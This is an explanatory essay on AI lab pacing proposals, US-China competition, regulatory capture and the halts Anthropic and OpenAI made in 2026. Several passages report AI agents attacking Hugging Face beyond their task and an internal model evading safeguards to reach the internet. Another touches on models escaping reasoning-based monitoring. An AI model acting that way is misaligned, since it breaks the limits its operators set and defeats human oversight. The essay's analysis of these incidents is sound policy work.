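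The longer delays that people hope for don't fit within the US lead. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that even "an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, but that is longer than most of his range for the US lead. Lifland, who thinks many years are necessary, concludes that the United States probably needs an international agreement.

This arithmetic assumes that Chinese labs would keep their speed, but they might slow down too. They learn a lot from American models, partly through distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. According to ChinaTalk's account of the institute's work, that advantage should give American labs a lead of about 13 months, but distillation cuts the lead by about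 half. If American labs held their models back for six more months, Chinese labs would have roughly six months' less progress to copy. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also predicts that American restraint would slow China.

The evidence on distillation is limited, and the effect may be shrinking. Anthropic says early results suggest its new safeguards have cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99%. If the safeguards keep working, the American lead should grow, leaving more time for a slowdown. But Chinese progress would then depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown would hold China back less.

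A longer lead may not make anyone more willing to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian recalls asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be to do so, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks people base their fear of China on whatever China has most of. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but power stations can't make up for a shortage of advanced chips. She also observes that one way to lengthen the lead is to push American AI forward, including through recursive self-improvement. That would speed up the work that pacing is supposed to slow.

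### "If you believe this, why do you build it?"

Developers who warn of catastrophe usually answer that a careful company at the front is better than none. Amodei (2026) makes the fullest case for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices AI developers make, and that a careful developer can improve its rivals' choices by publishing safety techniques and attracting staff who care about them, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then take more interest in it.

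He admits that it works better for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic draws others into the race to superintelligence as well as the race to be safe, and that its best practices are far from adequate.

A careful company can lower the risk of catastrophe by joining the race. Suppose that without it, a rival would build the first dangerous system, with a 20% chance of catastrophe. If the careful company joins, it has an even chance of finishing first, and its own system would carry a 10% risk. But the competition makes the rival hurry. Joining still lowers the overall risk if the rival's risk stays below 30%, since 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the safety work that nobody has time to do once the race speeds up. To justify joining, the company has to establish that its precautions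 are better than its rivals' and that its presence doesn't make them much faster or more careless.

The argument that a careful company should stay ahead can excuse anything if its only premise is that somebody worse might win. A company can always describe some competitor as less careful, and that competitor can use the same argument. It would justify training the next model and then cutting its tests short, because each step keeps the careful company ahead. Distrust of existing developers has already led people to start new competitors, including OpenAI and Anthropic. In most versions of Armstrong and colleagues' model, each new team makes a disaster more likely.

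A company that relies on this answer should therefore be able to name something it would refuse to do even if refusing meant losing the lead. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, and that it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The promise to stop is a real limit, but it depends on what the company's leaders believe, and outsiders can't tell when the condition has been met. The answer also doesn't count against a joint slowdown. It explains why a company might stay in a race that others won't leave, and that reason would disappear if the others agreed to slow down too.

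Amodei nevertheless rejects a general halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Anthropic argues that the political system in which developers create the most advanced AI will shape the rules for its use, and that authoritarian governments could use it for repression and military advantage. This is a serious reason to fear losing, and in the two-company example it adds a loss for whichever company slows alone. If that loss is more than 3, even a company that counts a catastrophe as −100 will keep going when its rival does. It would still slow if it could be sure that its rival was slowing too.

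### Checking a rival's promise

It is hard to verify that a developer has slowed down, even within one country. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its postponed training run. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, much like some bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee. It is hard to imagine the US or Chinese government giving the other's inspectors that much access.

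Computing power is easier to check from a distance, since training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes three measures. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in that chip's memory. Developers would keep records of their training runs so that inspectors could confirm that a declared run produced the model in the snapshot. Governments would track chips from the factory onwards to prevent anyone from secretly stockpiling them.

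Many chips are already in use without such software, and ChinaTalk notes that Chinese labs obtain American chips through smuggling and foreign cloud providers. Monitoring is most promising for detecting very large training runs. It protects much less against a small project with clever methods.

Advocates of an agreement disagree about what should come first. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the Chinese government were determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei puts global coordination third, after outside evaluators and cooperation among democracies, and would keep export controls on chips in the meantime. The controls protect the lead over China, but they also give China a reason to suspect that American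 talk of safety is meant to hold it back. Carlsmith accepts that restraint could unwisely give an advantage to authoritarian governments, but he thinks even limited or temporary success could make a significant difference.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states have less to gain from rushing AI development if they expect rivals to sabotage it. They expect a state that sees a rival close to dominance through AI to sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on data centres. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

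In the two-company example, such a threat lowers the prize for going on alone. With a loss of 20, a company no longer benefits from cheating on a rival that has slowed once the expected prize falls below 6.4. The threat can work without a treaty, but each state would have to notice the other's project in time and judge correctly how close it was. A mistake could start a war between nuclear powers, which is one of the catastrophes that slowing is supposed to prevent.

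### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026 Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to hold talks that the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and that it said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's Foreign Ministry said the talks would cover both the risks and the benefits of AI (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*).

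An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it wouldn't slow AI development. Donald Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military*. He claimed a lead of at least a year, perhaps a year and a half. A lead that long would allow a much longer slowdown than any American company has begun, but Trump treats it as something to protect, much as Qian predicts.

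Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington moved to tighten China's access to AI technology. According to the Chinese account, the two countries would cooperate more on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. The most specific result came from US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, who said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement could reduce the risk of an accidental war, but it doesn't limit how fast either country develops its models.

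## What have the leading developers proposed and actually slowed?

In 2026 the leading developers proposed much more slowing than they carried out. Amodei wants Congress to set a speed limit for the whole industry, and Altman wants a limit on how intelligent AI may become. Their companies have halted some of their own work, but only on certain models or activities.

### Amodei's September plan

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently on their own, and he compares research on their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a good argument against pausing to do alignment research, but it doesn't address the 2023 letter's other aim, shared safety protocols, which people could have written without better models.

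In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second is his alarm at the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a target unrelated to their task. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is more than a hundred times California's threshold for a catastrophic risk but far less than extinction, so his case for pacing doesn't require a high p(doom).

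Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, who would examine its training process and finished models, and would report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei concedes that parts of this are "legally challenging" and need government support, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

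Admitting evaluators is the only step a company can take by itself. Anthropic committed to doing so at once, and OpenAI followed. By late November Anthropic had begun working with evaluators, but Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the labs have not given evaluators the full access they were promised, partly to protect intellectual property. The shortfall is serious because Amodei relies on evaluators to confirm that companies keep their other promises.

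### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei welcomes it as support for having something like embedded evaluators across the industry.

An auditor might find that a company had broken its own safety rules, but none of these measures limits how fast the company may develop AI. Trump could therefore sign the accord without contradicting what he had said days earlier, that the United States would not be putting on brakes.

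### Five principles for a law

Anthropic had already asked for binding rules in June, having mostly supported transparency laws such as California's SB 53 until then. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the framework Anthropic published that month. Qualified outsiders would test models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and a government agency could block or withdraw a dangerous model. The rules would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

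Amodei's essay of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for a federal law:

1. Developers would assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, and would publicly report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test frontier models. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public.
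3. Every frontier company would give embedded evaluators roughly the access that its employees have.
4. A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait, and some safety work would be exempt.
5. The government would pace the frontier, preferably by blocking models that pass set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

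These rules would reach work inside the laboratory, which a law on product releases would miss.

Amodei wants the waiting period to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself with no human involvement. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon. If every model had to wait 60 days before working on the next, there could be at most six generations of models a year, however fast the training was. With a 90-day wait, there could be at most four. People would have that time to study each new model before it helped build another.

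The rule's effect would depend largely on what counts as "significantly" more capable. A developer might improve its models in steps too small to start the waiting period. Lifland's estimates of that effect assume that the rule covers every such step.

The fifth principle could be put into law in two ways. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies devote to making AI more capable, which is easier to check but also restricts harmless research. Amodei prefers to block any model that passes a set level of capability without adequate safeguards. This targets the danger more directly, but it requires tests that can show whether the safeguards are good enough. Testers could not determine whether Astra was safe, and an agency in the same position would have to decide whether to block a model without knowing if it was safe. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar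 la IA de frontera*, Amodei proposes no specific levels and would leave them to a qualified agency.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that the whole plan depends on the regulator. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he complains that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but never how to align the officials who could shut it down. He also thinks the rules would let established companies keep others out.

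The complaint about officials is partly unfair. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. He would also let states pass stricter laws, and he would keep companies liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they followed the federal rules. But an agency that could stop a company from training a model would still have great power, and he doesn't explain in detail how courts or Congress would restrain it.

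Other critics think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar responded to the essay by promoting his and Bernie Sanders' proposed bill to ban superintelligence. A pause in every country would remove Amodei's worry about authoritarian states, but not his other reasons for rejecting a pause, which are AI's benefits and his belief that developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. If he wouldn't, he and Casar disagree mainly about how dangerous AI is and how much people would lose by waiting, and an agreement with China would not resolve that.

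### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

Later on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. The week before, Axios had reported that some Anthropic employees expected humanity to safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei disputed the report and rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. Altman and Brockman also oppose a gradual handover.

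They propose two principles, which NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarises. The first would limit how much more intelligent than people a superintelligence can become, and the limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second would require developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before they go beyond each successive level of capability.

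The limit would apply even if researchers solved alignment. Altman and Brockman write that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", in a passage quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. A perfectly aligned system would do what people intended, but people who can't understand the choices in front of them may have no clear intention for it to follow, and they would have to trust whatever it recommended. If this argument is right, extra time for alignment research is not enough, because people also need some way to understand what they are approving.

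OpenAI would set the levels using perplexity, the measure Pachocki proposed, and other tests. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as unsure about the next piece of text as someone choosing between ten equally likely options. A lower score means better prediction. According to UA.News, Pachocki admitted that labs calculate perplexity differently, which makes their scores hard to compare.

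The way a model divides text may be one source of such differences. Suppose two models each give the same passage a probability of one in a million. If one reads the passage as six pieces, its perplexity is the sixth root of a million, which is 10. If the other reads it as three pieces, its perplexity is the cube root, which is 100. The models predict the passage equally well, but only one might appear to have reached a threshold. The labs could correct for this by agreeing on the test texts and measuring prediction per character. Even then, perplexity wouldn't show how a model compares with a person in intelligence, which Altman and Brockman want to limit.

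To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can monitor the model. Developers now monitor models partly by reading the reasoning they write out as they work. In Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman warns that this may become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down. A developer might therefore have to give up a more efficient design that nobody could monitor.

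OpenAI had already proposed limiting the pace of AI in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which suggested that the leading developers could agree to let frontier capability grow by only a certain amount each year. A new organisation would back the agreement, and an international authority would inspect the largest projects. The 2026 memo has a more specific measure but is vaguer about enforcement. UA.News points out that it does not explain what governments would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

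Altman and Brockman want shared standards so that careful developers don't fall behind careless ones. They also write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. As with Amodei's promise to stop, the company's own leaders would decide whether building it meant giving up that control.

Altman had gone further at the United Nations Security Council in September, where he said developers should not train AI systems unless they can make a strong case that people will remain in control, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. That would put the burden of proof on the developer before training begins, much as Bengio and Russell recommend.

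### What the companies stopped

OpenAI's halts followed incidents in which its AI agents got around security restrictions and reached outside systems without permission. Anthropic says no incident prompted its November delay. The table compares the two companies' halts after the Hugging Face attack.

| What stopped | For how long | Stated reason | What continued | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
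| OpenAI, after the July attack: a quarter of production engineering projects | During a "security sprint" | To free engineers to secure its systems | The other projects | Little beyond Brockman's account |
| OpenAI, September: training and evaluation of its most capable models | Until it was confident in additional safeguards | An internal model had evaded safeguards and reached the internet | Releases of advanced models | Little beyond OpenAI's account |
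| Anthropic, November: pre-training of its next flagship model | At least six weeks, until January | Better security and alignment | Smaller research projects and model releases | An October filing mentions a delay, but the original date is not public |
| Anthropic, November: general release of new frontier models | Until it can detect misuse better | To prevent misuse | Sales of existing models | Whether a model is on general sale |
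| Anthropic, November: use of each new frontier model for research on more capable ones | 14 days after training | To slow the automation of AI research | Alignment, security and safety research | Little without access to the company |

According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had also held its Mythos model back from February to June and had probably lost much of a lead of several months. Outsiders can see when a model goes on sale, but they usually can't tell when it was ready. The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 happened under export controls, so it is little evidence of Anthropic's willingness to slow down by choice.

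Alongside the November delay, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Many of the first group had worked on pre-training or other parts of building and running models. The company also set up restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal, and it says it fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The transfers probably set Anthropic back more than a change of date alone would, because those employees are no longer making its models more capable.

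Outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay slowed Anthropic. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the company had just finished pre-training other models and planned to spend the delay on later stages of their training. Another replies that if the delay were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside the company would probably reveal it.

Some evidence suggests the delay is real. In an October filing, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had recently decided to delay pre-training a new model by more than a month, and a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. Even Tech Trenches, which is scornful of the announcement, accepts that Anthropic moved something. The filing doesn't show what else the company did with the time, and Amodei acknowledges in the notes to his essay that smaller research projects will make up for part of the delay.

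Tech Trenches also compares the delay with an earlier pledge by Anthropic to slow down only if every rival did the same. The November delay is a stronger commitment because it doesn't depend on rivals, but Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough to resume.

The decision to resume can matter more than the length of a halt. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that wants OpenAI's nonprofit to keep control over safety, questions how OpenAI handled the events that led to the Hugging Face attack. It wants the nonprofit to answer for decisions including how quickly the company resumed training and testing the same models after only partial repairs. A short halt can be enough if engineers find and fix the fault, but without that fix even a long one achieves little.

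### The reasons the companies gave

None of the halts in the table relied on a p(doom). OpenAI stopped training because a particular safeguard had failed, and Anthropic because it wanted better security and alignment before training a more capable model. Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries "some fixed, random probability of disaster", because he thinks developers' choices change the odds. His own 2025 estimate of 25% is compatible with this view if it describes the risk given the choices he then expected people to make.

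A specific fault is a more practical reason for a halt than a p(doom), because engineers can repair a weakness in a test environment, try to break out again and decide whether to resume. They can't work out from a 25% chance of disaster what to repair or when they have finished. But a company could fix every weakness it had found and still not know whether a superintelligence would stay under control. The halts are good evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic worry about their security, but much weaker evidence that either company makes decisions out of fear of extinction.

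People also use p(doom) figures to argue against stopping. On StanislavKrym's post, a commenter supposes that AI has about an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic hurries, but only about 60% if a rival does. On those figures, Anthropic would make things worse by stopping alone. The argument depends on Anthropic being that much safer than its rivals, which nobody has measured.

### Releases in the meantime

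Rivals kept releasing models while Anthropic waited. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, and said the last ranked first on an index of coding agents. In September, Google executive Logan Kilpatrick had said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

The companies that called for pacing continued to release their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI kept launching advanced models and said they meant to moderate the pace of the work, not stop it. Amodei likewise wrote in his September essay that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

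Release dates don't reliably show whether a company has slowed its research. A model that goes on sale in November has already been pre-trained, so a company can release it while postponing the next training run. For the same reason, customers would notice Anthropic's delay only when its next flagship arrived, and they couldn't tell how late it was without knowing the original schedule.

The company's steps are also small compared with what Amodei thinks is necessary. He calls six weeks "very substantial", but he hopes for an extra year or two, and six weeks is about a ninth of a year. The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period he wants Congress to require. He presents these measures as experiments, and they can be useful as such. From the waiting period, for instance, Anthropic may learn how to separate safety research from work that makes models more capable.

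A six-week delay can't show whether Anthropic would accept a delay of a year, or what it would do if Google overtook it. Another delay in January, while rivals kept releasing models, would be better evidence that Anthropic is willing to slow down, because it would put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage. If the run starts on time, outsiders won't know whether the company met its standard or gave in to competition unless it publishes the standard and lets evaluators confirm the result.

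## Is a call to slow down a way to hold back competitors?

A company that slows down alone may lose ground to its rivals, but it may gain an advantage if it persuades the government to slow everyone. Critics of Anthropic say its proposals are meant to gain that advantage. The most prominent of these critics is David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser.

### How caution can pay

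In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described how a firm can profit by raising its rivals' costs, even if its own costs rise. Suppose a safety rule adds $1 to the leading company's cost of serving a customer and $3 to everyone else's. If the market price then rises by $2, the leader earns $1 more on each customer it keeps. It doesn't have to sell at a loss, as it would in a price war, and it profits even if all its rivals stay in business.

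AI safety rules mostly impose fixed costs, such as audits and reports, which are much the same for a large company as for a small one. These costs mainly discourage new companies from entering the market. Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged large companies' advantage in 2018, when Congress was considering rules for social media. He said compliance is something "a larger company like ours inherently just has the resources to go do", as quoted in Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026).

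In 1971 George Stigler set out the classic theory of regulatory capture, which holds that industries often seek regulation and that it then tends to serve them. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major airline in 40 years. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* cites the large Chicago meatpackers, who supported federal inspection because it reopened European markets to their meat. In 1906 they persuaded Congress to keep paying for the inspectors. According to the economist Patrick Newman, that year's law also extended federal requirements to their smaller competitors.

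Bruce Yandle's phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" describes the alliance behind many laws that restrict competition. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers wanted the same ban because it closed their legal competitors for the day. In the AI debate, the Baptists would be researchers who fear extinction and the bootlegger would be a company that profits from the rules, though Anthropic could be both. Yandle's theory explains why such laws pass, but it can't show whether the activity they restrict is harmful.

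The timing of a slowdown can matter as much as its cost. A leader benefits if a cap keeps every company at its current level, and a company that is behind benefits if the leaders stop while it catches up. Musk signed the 2023 letter and launched xAI the same year, so he can be suspected of wanting time to catch up. A warning can also advertise how powerful a product is. Critics can therefore find a selfish motive for almost any developer that asks for a slowdown, so finding one is weak evidence that it was the real motive.

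### Sacks's case

On a podcast in May 2025, Sacks accepted that losing control of AI was a legitimate worry but said Anthropic was hyping such worries beyond the evidence because it had "an agenda", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). That October he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that hurt startups. Jack Clark of Anthropic called the attack "perplexing", as The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports. He said simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit the whole industry.

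By August 2026 Sacks was attacking a plan for a body that would test models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the American driver-licensing offices known for long queues. He predicted that the queue would let China win and that the plan would become "pure regulatory capture". These complaints are in tension, because a queue for every model would slow Anthropic too and would help it only if the wait hurt its rivals more.

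Sacks responded to Amodei's September essay by telling Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he wrote that the two companies had a duopoly at the frontier, so they needed nobody's permission. He thought slowing down would also be good business, since a damaging cyberattack could expose them to huge liability and customers prefer predictable models. But if they demanded their preferred rules as a condition of slowing down, he wrote, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

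In October a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices leaked to Politico. Sacks objected to the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. He wrote in a post that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

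Sacks repeated the objection on 30 November, after Amodei's second essay. Leading models use about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and well-funded laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than small ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He also wrote that if a startup fine-tunes an open model for its own use and the original model is above the threshold, the startup "presumably inherits the full weight of the regime" (quoted in OhmyNews' *AI 속도조절론의 속내는 '인류 보호'가 아닌 경쟁자 제거?*).

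Anthropic usually answers the charge of regulatory capture by saying that the laws it supports exempt smaller developers. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold" of $500 million in annual revenue. WIRED replied that a few promising startups arguably could, now that a competitive frontier model costs billions. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the leaked draft bill in a longer reply, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The reply addresses four main criticisms, none of them about the 10²⁵ threshold.

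### Which models would each threshold cover?

Sacks's arithmetic is right, although 10²⁷ is an estimate because the leading laboratories don't publish their totals. For some open models, anyone can estimate the number of training operations by multiplying the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the number of pieces of text it trained on, then by six. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion pieces, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, uses only 37 billion of its parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion pieces, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴.

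| Model | Training operations | Over 10²⁵ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No | No |
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 2 × 10²⁵, an outside estimate | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No | No |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 5 × 10²⁶, an outside estimate | Yes | Yes | No |
| Leading models of late 2026 | about 10²⁷, Sacks's figure | Yes | Yes | Uncertain |

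A threshold of 10²⁵ would therefore cover models that nobody now considers frontier. But a threshold of 10²⁷ might miss some of the leading models, since "about 10²⁷" could mean slightly less.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also uses a threshold of 10²⁵. It presumes that a general-purpose model above that level poses a systemic risk, and the developer must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer can try to show that its model is an exception. European lawmakers had no obvious reason to protect Anthropic, so the number probably wasn't invented to exclude its rivals. But they chose it when GPT-4 was near the frontier, so it may not be right for 2026.

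The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also address Sacks's point about fine-tuning. A company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the original developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Congress could adopt a similar rule. Exempting all fine-tuning would be riskier, because even a little can remove a model's safeguards.

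Sacks's objection also omits the size condition in Anthropic's proposal. The Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) would regulate only developers that pass the 10²⁵-operation threshold and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a research budget above $1 billion. The size condition protects startups far better than the computing threshold does. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford.

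The law firm Baker Botts summarises the draft bill in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) and attributes the size condition to the framework. If the bill's definition of a covered developer includes the same condition, Sacks is mostly wrong about startups, but otherwise his objection is strong.

There is a good safety reason not to set the threshold too high. If training methods become three times as efficient every year, a run of 10²⁵ operations will match today's run of 10²⁷ in a little over four years. A threshold fixed at 10²⁷ would then miss models as capable as today's best. To account for this, Anthropic's framework includes a review of the criteria at least once a year and possibly a later threshold based on what models can do.

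When it endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, Anthropic accepted the law's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations as a starting point, while warning that it might miss some powerful models. The company still has to explain why it now proposes a threshold ten times lower, even though frontier models are trained with more compute than they were then. Outside researchers writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested relying mainly on the developer's characteristics, such as its annual spending on AI research. Most companies large enough to meet Anthropic's size condition probably train models above 10²⁶ operations anyway, so raising its proposed threshold to that level would exempt few of them.

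### Who would pay?

Anthropic would have to obey the rules it proposes, and its framework ties fines to worldwide revenue. This doesn't refute the charge that it is trying to hold back competitors, because a firm can gain from raising its rivals' costs even if its own costs also rise. The answer depends on how heavily the rules would burden each company.

*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026) reports that Anthropic was on course in August for $65 billion in annual revenue. If compliance cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would pay about 0.03% of that revenue, while a company with $500 million in revenue would pay 4%, a share about 130 times as large. Because the requirements apply only to developers above a certain size, the competitors they would burden most are mid-sized developers just above the threshold. Congress could help them by phasing in the requirements.

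Some of Amodei's other proposals would burden Anthropic very little. He wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off Chinese access to data centres abroad and act more firmly against distillation, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He argues that a longer American lead would give developers room to be careful, but it would also protect Anthropic's sales from cheaper imitations. These measures fit the capture theory better than the waiting period, which would slow Anthropic's own research.

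Safety advocates accuse Anthropic of self-interest too, but for nearly the opposite reason. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the leaked draft would make dangerous models harder to stop. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which must consider the harm to the developer. Outside evaluators could certify themselves, so developers could choose the least demanding one. The bill would also override some state laws. Hashim compares it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July.

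Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI is less critical of the draft, calling it "pretty reasonable" in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He suggests that even someone who takes safety seriously might limit the government's emergency powers, in case a president used them against a company he disliked. The administration had already clashed with Anthropic over export controls and defence contracts. Cimino likewise says that the power to block models needs safeguards against abuse. He has promised to revise the section on state laws.

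If Hashim is right, the draft mainly protects Anthropic from the government. A law that regulators can barely enforce would do little to hold back competitors, although they would still have to pay for audits. This is consistent with Stigler's theory, since an industry leader would like rules that impose paperwork on everyone and little risk on itself. But a strict bill is also consistent with the theory, as Sacks's complaints show. If critics would see capture in both a weak bill and a strict one, they cannot use the bill's strength to judge whether they are right.

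UA.News reports that the economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge for another reason. He argues that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly behind closed doors, whereas people are debating AI rules in public. The leak weakens his point, because Anthropic had shown its draft privately to a few congressional offices.

### Opponents have interests too

Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train frontier models, and a cap on computing power or tighter export controls would reduce its sales. Meta has released open models, and Townhall describes it as the competitor most exposed to a federal approval process. According to a report that Mowshowitz quotes when discussing Meta's opposition to AI regulation, the company put $65 million into politics during the midterm campaign and then took back $25 million. Sacks and Marc Andreessen are venture capitalists, and investors in startups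 generally benefit from light regulation.

Advocates of caution have financial ties of their own. Amodei wants METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, inside the laboratories, and Sacks complains that it is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Jaan Tallinn, who helped found the Future of Life Institute, is an investor in Anthropic, and Townhall notes that he directs money to groups that campaign on AI safety. His investment gives him a reason to want rules that favour Anthropic, but the prohibition on superintelligence that the institute demands could wipe out much of the investment's value.

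### When motive matters

The case for slowing is no weaker if Amodei profits from making it. Sacks may likewise benefit from light rules and still be right about the threshold, which anyone can check by counting operations and reading the bill.

In his September post, he even suggests that a selfish slowdown could be useful. If Anthropic holds back a model to avoid lawsuits, the public is protected as well as if the company had acted on principle, at least as long as the company's risk of being sued matches the risk to everyone else.

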